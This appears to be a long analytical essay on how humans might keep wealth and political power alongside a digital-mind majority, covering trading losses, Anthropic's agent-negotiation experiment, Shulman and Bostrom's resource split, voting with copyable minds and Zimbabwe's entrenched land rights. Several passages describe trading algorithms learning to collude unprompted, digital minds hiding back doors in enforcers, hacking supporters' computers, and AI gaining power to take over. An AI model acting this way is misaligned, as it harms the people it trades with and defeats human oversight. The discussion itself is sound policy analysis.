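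Traders raced each other an average of 537 times a day over the shares of each of the hundred largest companies, or about once a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, at least 20,000 times as long. The races in a typical large company's shares took up less than a twentieth of a second a day but accounted for 22% of the value traded. Six firms won 82% of the races.

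The average race was worth about £2. Spread over all other trading, the races cost investors about 0.005% of the amount traded, so a saver who put $100,000 into shares would lose about $5. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. The world's shares are worth roughly $100 trillion, so the central estimate is about 0.005% of their value each year.

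That estimate extrapolates from one exchange's 2015 data and leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. But even if the true figure were ten times as high, it would hardly affect someone saving for retirement. Fast traders can profit only when somebody trades or leaves an offer standing, and patient investors rarely do either.

### Trading on worse information

People who trade often against better-informed investors lose much more. *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) used records of every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1995 to 1999, which identified individuals and institutions. It compared the later performance of shares that individuals bought with that of shares they sold.

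Trading reduced individual investors' returns in Taiwan by 3.8 percentage points a year, a total loss equal to 2.2% of national output. Institutions gained 1.5 points. Taxes and commissions made up about two thirds of the individuals' loss, and slightly over a quarter, or about one point a year, came from buying and selling the wrong shares. Almost all of these trading losses came from aggressive orders, which are priced to trade immediately. An investor who wants to trade immediately has to accept a price chosen by another trader, who may have done more research.

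One percentage point is about two hundred times the yearly cost of the speed races. Digital minds would probably be better informed than people as well as faster, since they could read every company's accounts and test thousands of forecasts before a person finished one report. A human who picked shares in competition with them might do worse than individual investors in Taiwan did.

### What index funds avoid

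A human can buy an index fund, which holds every company on a list in proportion to its value, instead of picking shares. The economist William Sharpe pointed out in 1991 that investors who hold the whole market must earn its average return before costs. All other investors, as a group, must earn that average too, so one trader can beat it only if another falls short. If this held exactly, a human who knew nothing about business could earn the same return as the average digital mind.

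*Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (Pedersen, 2018) shows that Sharpe's argument that active investors as a group earn the market return before fees holds exactly only while the set of shares stays the same. (Pedersen is a principal at AQR, an investment firm that sells active management.) Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, so index funds have to trade to keep matching the market. An investor who owned every share on the main American exchanges in 1926 and never traded again would have owned only about 60% of the market ten years later.

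Owning a smaller fraction does not by itself make people poorer. If a company worth $100 million sells another $100 million of shares at a fair price, its original owners hold half of a company worth $200 million, so their stake is still worth $100 million. The original owners lose money if the new shares sell for less than a fair price, and the buyers lose money if the shares sell for more.

Index funds tend to lose from such mistakes. Companies going public have typically sold their shares for 10% to 20% less than the price when public trading began. Informed investors buy most of the underpriced shares, and index funds buy later at the higher price. New listings add about 1.2% to the market each year, so Pedersen estimates that this costs an index investor about 0.18% a year, and that further share sales by companies already on the market cost another 0.06%.

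Funds also lose money when an index changes, because other traders can buy a company's shares before the funds have to. Pedersen cites an outdated estimate that this costs funds that follow the S&P 500 0.21% to 0.28% a year. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2024) finds that the average price jump when a company joins that index fell from 7.4% in the 1990s to less than 1% over the past decade. If the cost fell in proportion, it is now a few hundredths of a percent a year.

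The sellers may be a more lasting problem. Sammon and Shim (2024) find that when index funds buy, companies themselves supply almost all the shares, apparently in large part by paying staff in stock. A company usually knows more about its own prospects than any fund does. Later work by Sammon and Shim, quoted in Swedroe's *The Hidden Costs of Index Replication*, finds that index funds buy when companies issue shares at high prices and sell when companies buy them back at low ones. Funds that adjusted their holdings once a year instead of every quarter would have earned about 0.25% more a year.

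If most minds were digital, digital minds would run the companies, receive shares as pay and decide when to sell them to human-owned funds. Those funds also could not safely wait a year before adjusting their holdings. In an economy that doubles every month, nearly all the wealth would by then be less than a year old, and much of it might be in young firms that no index holds.

Fund managers can also favour themselves over their investors. Around 2000, many American funds that held Asian shares calculated their price each afternoon from Asian closing prices that were more than twelve hours old. A trader who saw good news in New York could buy into such a fund at the old price and sell the next day, at the expense of its long-term investors. Stale prices on an exchange cost patient investors almost nothing, but the economist Eric Zitzewitz estimated that investors in international funds lost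 roughly 1% of their money to this kind of trading in 2001. In 2003 New York's attorney general found that some managers had let a hedge fund, Canary Capital, trade in and out of their funds in return for placing other money with them.

### Small losses in an economy that doubles every month

An investor's share of the economy shrinks if her wealth grows more slowly than the average. Suppose the economy doubles every month, as Hanson forecasts, and human investors lose 1% a month relative to the average. Their wealth is then multiplied by 1.98 each month instead of 2. After 24 months they keep this much of their original share:

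0.99^24 ≈ 79%

If they lose 5% a month, they keep 0.95^24, or about 29%.

Slow investors would still be far richer than before. After 24 doublings, the economy would be about 17 million times as large, and an investor who kept 29% of her share and spent nothing would have nearly five million times her original wealth. Her smaller share would matter mainly for things whose prices rise with the economy, such as land, as it would for the human owners in Millidge's argument.

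Control of companies also depends on shares of ownership rather than absolute wealth. If humans began with 60% of all shareholder votes and lost 1% of their remaining share each month, they would hold about 47% of the votes after two years. At 5% a month, they would hold less than 18%.

The monthly loss is hard to estimate. If costs depend on calendar time, today's yearly costs would be trivial over two years. But costs that arise from new companies and new shares might depend on how much the economy grows. A month in which the economy doubled would then bring as much loss as the fifteen years or so that doubling takes now. The table shows the effect of today's costs on that assumption.

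| Source of the loss | Cost a year today | Cost each time the economy doubles | Share left after 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed races, averaged over the world's shares | 0.005% | 0.08% | 98% |
| Share issues, for an index investor | 0.24% | 3.5% | 42% |
| Choosing the wrong shares, for individuals in Taiwan | 1% | 14% | 3% |
| All trading costs, for individuals in Taiwan | 3.8% | 44% | Less than a millionth |

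The assumption is most reasonable for share issues, since a faster-growing economy needs more new capital. It is weakest for the losses in Taiwan, which depend on how often people trade. Humans could avoid most of those trading losses by trading less, but an index investor could not avoid new issues without falling behind.

### Agents of unequal strength

People will still have to bargain over homes, insurance and services, where index funds can't help them. They might have AI agents do it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when some agents are better than others. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend, told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled over real belongings for a week without consulting them.

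Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees exchanged goods based on the deals from one of the all-Opus versions, which produced 186 deals worth slightly over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its owner about 12% to 13% on each deal. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person.

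The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, and ranked the results after seeing both. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. The sample is too small to rule out that some people sensed a difference.

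The participants were colleagues trading cheap goods, and Opus may have earned more partly by finding more eager buyers rather than by haggling better. Anthropic also sells both models and benefits if customers believe the stronger one is worth paying for. But a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues also found that larger models negotiate better.

Participants could not make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain hard, since aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for sellers' original asking prices. But Imas, Lee and Misra found in 2025 that people's instructions affect how well their agents do, so Anthropic's result may not hold generally.

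The gap on each deal was more than two thousand times the cost of the speed races on each trade. On a stock exchange, many buyers and sellers compete over identical shares at a public price, so a slow investor gets nearly the same price as a fast one. The owner of a used bike has no such price. Humans dealing with more capable minds would therefore be safer buying standard goods at posted prices from competing sellers than negotiating each purchase.

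### Algorithms that stop competing

Competition among fast traders keeps prices close to fair for everyone else. If a few of them learned to stop competing, slow investors would pay more. Six firms already win most of the races to trade first in London.

In a 2025 working paper, the finance researchers Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested this possibility in a simulated market. Their trading algorithms had private information about what an asset was worth and learned by trial and error how much to trade on it. Heavy trading reveals a trader's information by moving the price, which leaves less profit for the other traders. The algorithms learned to trade less heavily and so earned more than they would have if they had competed, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not send each other messages.

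The algorithms reached this result in two ways. In some markets, an unusual price movement led all of them to trade heavily for a while, which made it unprofitable for any one of them to trade heavily on its own. In noisier markets, each tried heavy trading, got poor results by chance and abandoned it too soon. Because they learned in the same way, they made the same mistake, which happened to be profitable for all of them.

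A simulation with a few simple algorithms is weak evidence about real exchanges, where new firms can enter and undercut the others. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found more direct evidence in retail, by studying German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In local markets with two stations, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software.

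American law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but algorithms that never communicate have made no agreement that a court could find. Regulators could instead ban certain results, such as profits far above cost, or require rivals to use different software. To enforce either rule, regulators would need to understand the market as well as the traders do.

### How well the defences would work

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges replace continuous trading with auctions held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange would match all the orders from each interval at a single price. A lead of 5 millionths of a second would then matter only if news arrived in the last 5 millionths of a second before an auction, or about one time in 20,000. Fast traders who wanted the same stale offer would also have to bid against one another, so most of the gain would go to the seller. Aquilina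 and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%.

Some exchanges have tried a smaller change. IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second so that it can update certain standing orders before fast traders can trade against them. The firms that profit from the races have good reason to oppose such changes, and in a society with a digital majority they might also own the exchanges or control the regulator.

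Slowing a market protects investors much less from traders who know more than from traders who are merely faster. Taiwan's exchange already matched orders in batches, once or twice every 90 seconds, when its individual investors were losing 3.8 percentage points a year. Even if a market opened only once a day, a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would have the equivalent of nearly three years to think between auctions.

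A legal duty of loyalty requires managers to put their clients' interests before their own. American fund managers already owed their investors this duty when some of them let Canary trade at old prices. The duty is easier to enforce when clients can check the result without understanding how the manager got it. Index funds are unusually easy to check, because anyone can compare a fund's return with the published index. This comparison would quickly reveal a manager who secretly kept five percentage points of a 30% return. It would not reveal a manager who sold overpriced new shares to every fund following the same index, because the index itself would include the loss.

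Claims that nobody can sell, like the Osage headrights, would protect humans from making bad trades, but would not stop companies from issuing new shares to others on favourable terms. To maintain their share of ownership, humans would need a right to a fixed percentage of every new share issue, including those of companies that do not exist yet. If companies had to give humans 5% of all new shares for free, this would be a tax on whoever founded or financed them, and digital minds would have the same reasons to repeal it as any other tax.

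Owners who cannot sell also have to live on dividends. A company that can double its capital in a month has little reason to pay any, so a human might own a valuable share and still be unable to buy food. An unsellable claim would therefore need to guarantee a minimum payment large enough to live on even if food and energy became more expensive.

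## Shulman and Bostrom's proposal: dividing resources and votes with digital minds

A guaranteed payment to every human would need a moral defence as well as a legal one, because digital minds might be able to do far more good with the same money. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving digital minds nearly everything and reserving a tiny share for humans, who could still be rich if the economy were large enough. They also ask how to run elections when voters can copy themselves.

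### Minds that gain more from the same resources

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible, seems to require sacrificing everyone to them. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the politer term "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human.

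Shulman and Bostrom give nine reasons to expect such beings. Three also appear in the case for a digital majority: digital minds could be easy to copy, cheap to maintain and fast enough to experience many years of life in one calendar year.

The other six concern how engineers might design a mind. Humans get bored and full, and engineers could leave out those limits on pleasure. They might also create pleasures more intense than any human can feel. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much, which is an evolutionary reason for our worst pains to be stronger than our best pleasures. If well-being means getting what you want, engineers could build a mind that wants only something trivial, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist, or perhaps one whose desires are stronger than ours. If well-being includes goods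 such as friendship and virtue, a digital mind could have more of those too. It would also be a coincidence if human-sized brains were the most efficient at producing well-being.

Mathers argues in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* that the first reason confuses individuals with groups. A trillion digital minds might have more total well-being than eight billion humans, but this doesn't show that any one of them gets more well-being from a given amount of resources. Mathers is right, though the other eight reasons don't depend on numbers. Mathers also doubts that a mind that never tired of one pleasure would ever do anything else.

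Mathers also complains that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds would be cheap to maintain. A rough comparison of energy use supports their claim. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, roughly matches the brain's estimated 10^15 operations a second and draws 700 watts. A human body uses only about 100 watts, but heating, transport and industry bring the average person's total energy use to about 2,500 watts. It is unknown whether such a chip could run a humanlike mind.

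If super-beneficiaries existed, a strict utilitarian would give them everything and let humanity die out once humans were no longer useful. Most other moral theories don't require people to give away their own property. But even ordinary principles of equal treatment could endanger humans who rely on public payments. Suppose governments spend $160 trillion a year to pay eight billion humans $20,000 each. If a trillion digital minds join the scheme and the budget stays the same, everyone gets about $159 a year, which a digital mind might be able to live on but a human could not.

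Mathers replies that equal treatment need not mean equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people extra because they need more, and few consider this unfair. Governments could pay humans more for the same reason. This answers the objection that unequal payments are unjust, but the budget could still run out as the number of digital minds it has to support grows.

### A ten-thousandth for humans

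Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, or giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian would consider the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds would make the economy much larger.

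Digital minds would lose very little under the split. If their economy doubled every month, giving up 0.01% of it would delay their growth by about six minutes.

With a 0.01% share of the economy, humans would be richer than today only once the economy had grown more than 10,000-fold, which is slightly over thirteen doublings. That would take about 13 months at the growth rate Hanson forecasts, but about 200 years at today's rate. If the economy had grown only a hundredfold, the average person would receive about $140 a year. A safer agreement would guarantee humans a fixed standard of living first and switch to a percentage later.

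Mathers points out that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain the 90% figure. They presumably assume that extra money matters less as people get richer, but the result depends on how much less. Suppose each doubling of income above subsistence adds the same amount of well-being. Accepting 0.01% then means giving up about 13 doublings, which is a tenth of the total only if humans could otherwise have had 133, or an income of about 10^40 times subsistence. Now suppose each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Ten times subsistence then provides 90% of the greatest possible well-being, and the economy only has to be large enough to give each human 100,000 times subsistence if humans kept everything. The claim that humans could be richer than today is therefore much safer than the claim that they would hardly miss the other 99.99%.

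In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest larger and smaller minimums. They think there is a plausible case for giving each person a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and a weaker one for giving present-day humanity about 10% of them. For eight billion people, a quadrillionth each totals 0.0008%, less than a tenth of the share in the original compromise. They also note that utilitarians don't care where or when well-being occurs. Utilitarians could therefore accept distant galaxies and leave nearby resources to humans.

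### Uncertainty and timing

The compromise is also attractive to someone who doesn't know which moral view is right. Suppose we score each policy from 0 to 1 on each view, and the split gets 0.9999 from the utilitarian view and 0.9 from the human-centred one. Each view gives its own favourite policy 1 and the other view's favourite roughly 0. If p is the probability that the utilitarian view is correct, the expected score of the split is:

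0.9999p + 0.9(1 − p)

Giving super-beneficiaries everything scores p, and giving humans everything scores 1 − p. The split is better than both as long as p is between about 9% and 99.99%. However, this calculation treats the two views as having equal stakes. A utilitarian might reply that trillions of lives should count for more than billions. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would favour giving super-beneficiaries everything, but they find it more plausible to set something aside for humans.

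Shulman and Bostrom would like people to agree on the compromise before super-beneficiaries exist. At that stage, people with different moral views can each give up some chance of their ideal outcome in return for protection against their worst one. Once super-beneficiaries exist, the stronger side has less reason to share.

The moral arguments also change once the new minds exist. Some philosophers hold that we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more people who would be happy. On that view, humans may refuse to create super-beneficiaries, but cannot ignore their interests once they exist.

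### Voting when voters can be copied

Suppose a country's hundred million voters are split 60 to 40. The losing side could win by making slightly over twenty million copies of one loyal digital supporter, then shut them down the day after the election. Even counting such voters would be difficult. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) note in *Artificial Persons* that "one person, one vote" assumes persons who stay separate, whereas an AI might split into many copies and later merge them again.

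A society with digital minds could change who may create voters, how much each vote counts, or who may vote at all.

| Rule | Cost to humans | Cost to digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, but copying requires a permit | Whoever issues permits can shape the electorate | They lose the freedom to reproduce |
| Copies share the original's vote | Someone must decide how many votes a new kind of AI gets | Copies that have grown apart each have almost no say |
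| Humans and digital minds elect separate chambers, and both must approve each law | They can block laws but cannot pass any alone | A small minority can block what nearly everyone else wants |
| Digital minds have no vote | They live among a majority with no lawful way to change the government | They have no say in the laws they must obey |

Shulman and Bostrom defend permits for creating digital minds by asking what we would do if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. We would probably limit births, either with quotas or by making parents deposit enough money to raise each child. If such limits would be fair for humans, they may be fair for digital minds too.

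A permit system that allows steady growth only delays a digital majority. If digital minds began at 1% of the human population and permits let their numbers grow by 10% a year, there would be as many digital minds as humans in 49 years. To keep a human majority, the system would have to cap the number of digital minds permanently.

If illegal copies of digital minds could vote, people would have a reason to make them, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the copies' political power. But this punishes the copies for what their creator did. Enforcing the limits would also require inspectors to look inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman propose digital inspectors that report crimes and then erase everything else they saw.

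If copies share one vote, a person with a million copies still has one vote in total, so there is no incentive to create copies for an election. This rule suits emulations better than AIs built from scratch, which have no human original whose vote they could share. In *Ideas wanted*, a forum discussion begun by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one participant suggests making copies wait to vote, as children do. If the wait were eighteen years of the copy's own experience, an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would complete it in under a week. If it were eighteen calendar years, the same emulation would experience 18,000 years without a vote. Another participant asks whether faster minds should get more votes, since they live longer under each government, but this would let anyone who could afford faster hardware buy political power.

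Separate chambers would prevent copying from changing the balance between humans and digital minds, provided lawmakers could decide which chamber an emulated human belonged to. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the more drastic possibility of humans and artificial persons living under separate constitutions and dealing with each other somewhat as nations do. They leave open whether a member of one group could choose to join the other. Under either arrangement, digital minds would find human debate slow, just as Hanson's ems would find human courts slow.

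Moravec would deny robots the vote, and some who want to give AIs other rights agree. *personhood for digital minds is good* argues that digital minds should be allowed to take part in markets, as companies do, but not to vote, because we have no good defence yet against copies flooding elections. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that giving companies votes would give extra votes to the people who control them. The same would be true of an AI that obeyed its owner, but not of one that decided for itself how to vote.

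The moral harm of having no vote is clearest for minds like ours. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe an imaginary AI called Emma, who thinks much like an ordinary adult. She must live under laws she cannot influence, and her developer won't let her form political opinions in case they annoy customers. However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which supports property and contract rights for digital people, warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over by giving them more legitimate power.

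### Is it fair to favour humans?

Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the charge that privileges for humans would resemble racial supremacy. They propose that two minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. Even if communities may favour their own members, as states favour citizens over foreigners, this may not justify favouring all humans over AIs. An AI that has worked in a town's hospital for years may belong to that community more than a human stranger on another continent does.

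Whether the compromise favours humans depends on how many digital minds there are. A 0.01% share gives each human about as much as each digital mind if digital minds outnumber humans by 10,000 to one, and about a hundred times as much if they outnumber humans by a million to one. Shulman and Bostrom compare this larger share per human to the support that societies give elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison supports the compromise better if digital minds are comfortable than if they are dying for lack of computing power.

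Mathers points out that the principle about what minds are made of applies only to minds with the same conscious experience, so someone who thinks only biological brains can be conscious could accept it and still give digital minds nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would close this gap by basing political rights on the abilities to act on a sense of justice and to form and pursue an idea of a good life, rather than on consciousness. They believe an AI could have both abilities without feeling anything, though they think no current AI has both.

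Davis, in *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, objects more fundamentally that rights, consent and compensation suit evolved creatures, who resent being forced to serve. Davis imagines campaign bots that keep flooding social media after their candidate has lost. Silencing them might hurt them as much as suffocation hurts a human, because their training made them want to speak. Davis sees the problem as their makers having given them the wrong aims, not as the exploitation of workers. An AI that wanted only what its makers wanted would have no use for wages. A commenter, apparently Shulman or Bostrom, agrees that human analogies may work poorly here but replies that reasoning from first principles could be just as unreliable.

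Davis's argument also applies to voting. If a company chooses what a digital mind wants, giving that mind a vote may amount to giving the company one. A fair voting rule would therefore have to account for who shaped the voters as well as how many there are.

Others would avoid the problem by never creating such minds. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that humans have moral reason to oppose creating beings whose claims would outweigh their own. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of 2026 likewise opposes designing AIs that would deserve legal personhood. Not creating these minds would protect humans from having to share resources and votes, but on views that value good new lives, it would lose most of the future's potential value. A ban would also have to work everywhere. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think artificial persons would probably result from deliberate design, which would make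 a ban easier to enforce. If Caviola is right that engineers could create a wish for independence by accident, banning deliberate attempts would not be enough.

### Who would enforce the bargain

Davis thinks the 0.01% share would be an excellent deal for humans, even if the other side wanted only to make paperclips, but knows of no way to make such a deal and be sure of it. The share's small size helps only if digital minds care about humans enough to give up a very small gain, since minds that didn't care at all would still benefit from taking it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise a similar worry about justice in general. The philosopher John Rawls thought people need fair rules because they are roughly equal in power and can all be harmed, but humans and artificial persons may not meet either condition.

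Shulman and Bostrom mainly suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the agreement and will design later generations to want the same. Some philosophers object to engineering a child's desires, and the objection may apply to digital minds too. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give an AI some desires, so they may as well choose good ones, and that a mild wish to respect humans need not conflict with anything else the AI wants.

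This support could still fade. Suppose 90% of digital minds favour the agreement, and support in each generation is 99% of what it was in the previous one. Supporters would lose their majority after 59 generations, which would take less than five years if a new generation appeared every month. Attackers could end that majority sooner by hacking the supporters' computers and running other minds on them.

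Bostrom and Shulman suggest that identical AI enforcers could protect minority rights indefinitely, because exact copying would prevent gradual drift, though they admit that the same method could preserve a tyranny. They also warn against making too many permanent choices early, since a mistake might leave no one wanting to correct it.

Digital minds could hide a back door in any enforcer they built, as Assadi warns. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest that the less capable side design the enforcer and the more capable side inspect it. Humans could design one only while they still knew how to build something strong enough to restrain digital minds.

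## Zimbabwe's 1980 constitution and the limits of entrenched rights

Humans could write their property and voting rights into a constitution before digital minds become the majority. The white minority in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, made a similar bargain in 1979. Whites were about 3% of the population, owned much of the best farmland and were losing a guerrilla war. At a conference at Lancaster House in London, their leaders accepted majority rule in return for reserved seats in parliament and a property clause that the new majority could not easily change. Both protections lasted for their agreed terms. Ten years after the property protection expired, the government began seizing white-owned farms.

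### The land and the settlement

Whites had acquired the land through conquest and then through law. Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company occupied the country in 1890, gave farms to settlers and crushed uprisings in 1896 and 1897. The Land Apportionment Act of 1930 reserved about half the country for some 50,000 whites and about 30% for roughly a million Africans, who could no longer buy land in the white areas. Over the following decades, officials moved black families off land reserved for whites. By 1980 about 6,000 white farmers owned some 15 million hectares, close to 40% of the country, or roughly 2,500 hectares each. Some 700,000 black families farmed a similar area of mostly poorer land, or little more than 20 hectares each.

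The majority saw a rule against taking land without compensation as protecting people who had gained from earlier takings without compensation. The grievance was strong, although many owners had paid the market price for their farms, some after independence. Digital minds might have a similar complaint about human fortunes that came from the unpaid work of earlier digital minds.

The summary of the agreed constitution, reprinted in Politicsweb's *Zimbabwe's founding constitution*, shows how the parties entrenched the minority's rights, making them harder to change than ordinary law.

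| Provision | Votes needed in the House of Assembly to change it | When that rule expired |
|---|---|---|
| White seats: 20 of 100 in the House and 10 of 40 in the Senate | All 100 | After seven years, in 1987 |
| Declaration of Rights, including property | All 100 | After ten years, in 1990 |
| Most other provisions | 70 | No expiry date |

Amendments also needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but the House could override a refusal after 180 days. The reserved seats gave whites, together with the small Asian and mixed-race communities who voted on the same roll, far more members than their share of the population would have given them. Even so, twenty members could not stop an ordinary law, and they were eleven short of the 31 needed to block an ordinary amendment. Their power came mainly from the unanimity rule, which let any one of them block a change to the protected clauses.

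Under the property clause, the state could take land for farm settlement only if the owner was under-using it. It had to pay adequate compensation promptly and get a court order if the owner objected. Owners could send the money abroad. The clause also covered pension rights, and former officials could receive their pensions in other countries.

### Ten years of protection

Robert Mugabe's party won 57 seats in the 1980 election and Joshua Nkomo's won 20. Together they could have passed any amendment that needed 70 votes, but they could not change the property clause. The government mostly bought farms from owners who wanted to sell, and Britain paid half the cost. The government had planned to resettle 162,000 families, but by 1990 it had found land for only about 52,000.

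It is hard to know how much of this restraint was due to the constitution. White farmers grew much of the country's export crops, foreign donors were watching, and Mugabe had seen neighbouring Mozambique's economy suffer when its Portuguese settlers left. The best evidence that the clauses made a difference is that parliament changed both within about a year of their expiry.

The same constitution protected other people much less effectively. It gave the right to life the same protection as the right to property, and repealing it would have required the consent of all 100 members of parliament. Yet from 1983, an army brigade killed thousands of civilians, as many as 20,000 by some estimates, in Matabeleland, where Nkomo had most of his support. White farmers had economic value to the state and foreign governments that cared about them, while most of these villagers had neither. This suggests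 the property clause worked partly because Zimbabwe's government had other reasons to respect it.

### After the clauses expired

Parliament abolished the white seats in 1987, within months of the end of the seven years. The remaining members then filled the vacancies with the government's nominees, about half of whom were white. Mugabe's and Nkomo's parties merged soon afterwards, and the new party held 99% of the seats in the House. The requirement for a 70% vote to amend the constitution then offered little protection, because one party could meet it alone.

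In 1990 parliament rewrote the property clause. The state could take any farmland, whether or not the owner was using it, and had to pay only "fair" compensation within a reasonable time. Land reform still moved slowly, because the government was short of money and disagreed with Britain over who should pay. In 1997 a new British government said it had no special responsibility to pay for land purchases.

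Mugabe put a new draft constitution to voters in February 2000. It would have shifted the duty to pay for farmland taken by the state from the state to Britain. About 55% of voters rejected the draft. Within weeks, veterans of the independence war began occupying farms with the government's support. In April parliament added much the same land clause to the existing constitution, as section 16A of *The Constitution of Zimbabwe* (2000). The ruling party held all but a few seats in parliament, so it could pass the clause despite the referendum result.

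The Supreme Court ruled for the farmers in late 2000, finding the seizures unlawful, but the police did not stop the seizures. War veterans stormed the court building, and ministers told the chief justice, Anthony Gubbay, that they could not guarantee his safety. He retired early in 2001, and under his successor the court approved the programme.

The amendment rule did cause the government one real delay. In June 2000 the opposition won almost half the elected seats, which left the ruling party short of the two thirds it now needed to amend the constitution, even counting the roughly thirty members whom the president appointed or could influence. The party regained two thirds in the March 2005 election, and by September it had passed an amendment that transferred listed farms to the state and barred courts from hearing challenges to the seizures. Owners could go to court only over the amount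 of compensation for improvements, such as buildings and irrigation.

Pensions lost their value without any amendment to the constitution, which still obliged the state to pay them. Hyperinflation had made pensions fixed in Zimbabwean dollars worthless by the time the country gave up its currency in 2009.

### Appeals outside the country

Zimbabwe's courts would not help Mike Campbell, a white farmer, so he took his case to the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community, a group of states that includes Zimbabwe. In November 2008 the tribunal ruled for him and 77 other farmers. It found that Zimbabwe had denied them access to its courts, discriminated against them by race and failed to compensate them. Attackers had abducted and beaten Campbell a few months earlier, and in 2009 a fire destroyed his house.

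Zimbabwe refused to obey the tribunal, which had no police of its own and could only report the refusal to the heads of the member states, one of whom was Mugabe. These leaders suspended the tribunal in 2010. In 2012, because some private citizens had won cases there, the leaders ended citizens' right to sue by deciding that any future version would hear only disputes between states. The farmers recovered a little money in South Africa, where courts let them auction a Cape Town house owned by the Zimbabwean government.

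Zimbabwe repealed the 1980 constitution in 2013, but the new one kept the limit on compensation for most white farmers. In 2020 the government agreed to pay about 4,000 of them $3.5 billion for improvements and nothing for the land. By autumn 2026 it had paid $508 million, including $12.6 million in cash, according to The Zimbabwean's *White Zimbabwean Farmers Reportedly Return 25 Years After Mugabe Seizures* (2026). ABC Color's *Zimbabue pagó cerca de 521 millones de dólares a granjeros blancos* (2026) counts the cash separately, for a total of about $521 million, and reports that 623 farmers have benefited. The cash is less than 0.4% of the promised $3.5 billion.

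The rest is in government bonds that mature in two to ten years and pay 2% interest, according to The Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwe allocates further US$30 million as compensation programme for former commercial farmers*. Few investors would lend to Zimbabwe at that rate. If they wanted 15% a year, a ten-year bond with a face value of $100 would be worth only about $35. Japan's government had paid off the samurai in much the same way.

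Farmers from countries that had investment treaties with Zimbabwe have done better. The government owes them for the land as well as the improvements. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Pays U.S.$40m in Compensation to BIPPA-Protected Former White Farmers* (2026) reports that the government has paid $40 million for 93 such farms. That is about 31% of the farmers' total claims, which The Zimbabwe Mail puts at $130.5 million. Most of these owners are Dutch, Swiss or German.

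An outside guarantor therefore seems to have helped, though it took more than twenty years. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the treaty claims total less than 4% of the larger settlement and are much easier to pay. Zimbabwe also has a selfish reason to pay both groups, because it has been in default since 1999 and wants to borrow abroad again (New Zimbabwe, *Zimbabwe’s payments to former white farmers reach $508million*, 2026). A digital majority that financed itself would not need to reassure foreign lenders.

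The Zimbabwean reports that about 400 white farmers have returned to work the land in joint ventures with black holders of land grants, who need their expertise, but none of them has recovered the old title deeds.

### Other ways to entrench a right

Article 79 of Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that touches human dignity, democracy or the federal system. The drafters included it because they remembered 1933, when Hitler got the two-thirds majority he needed for dictatorial powers by arresting Communist members of parliament and intimidating others. The right to property does not have this protection. Even the protected principles depend on judges who will strike down an unlawful amendment and officials who will obey those judges. The constitution also lapses if the German people freely adopt another, so a digital majority of citizens could try to replace the whole document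 instead of amending it.

Under the US constitution, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Each state has two senators, whether it has fewer than 600,000 people, like Wyoming, or about 39 million, like California. Wyoming would keep this protection even if California's population grew much larger.

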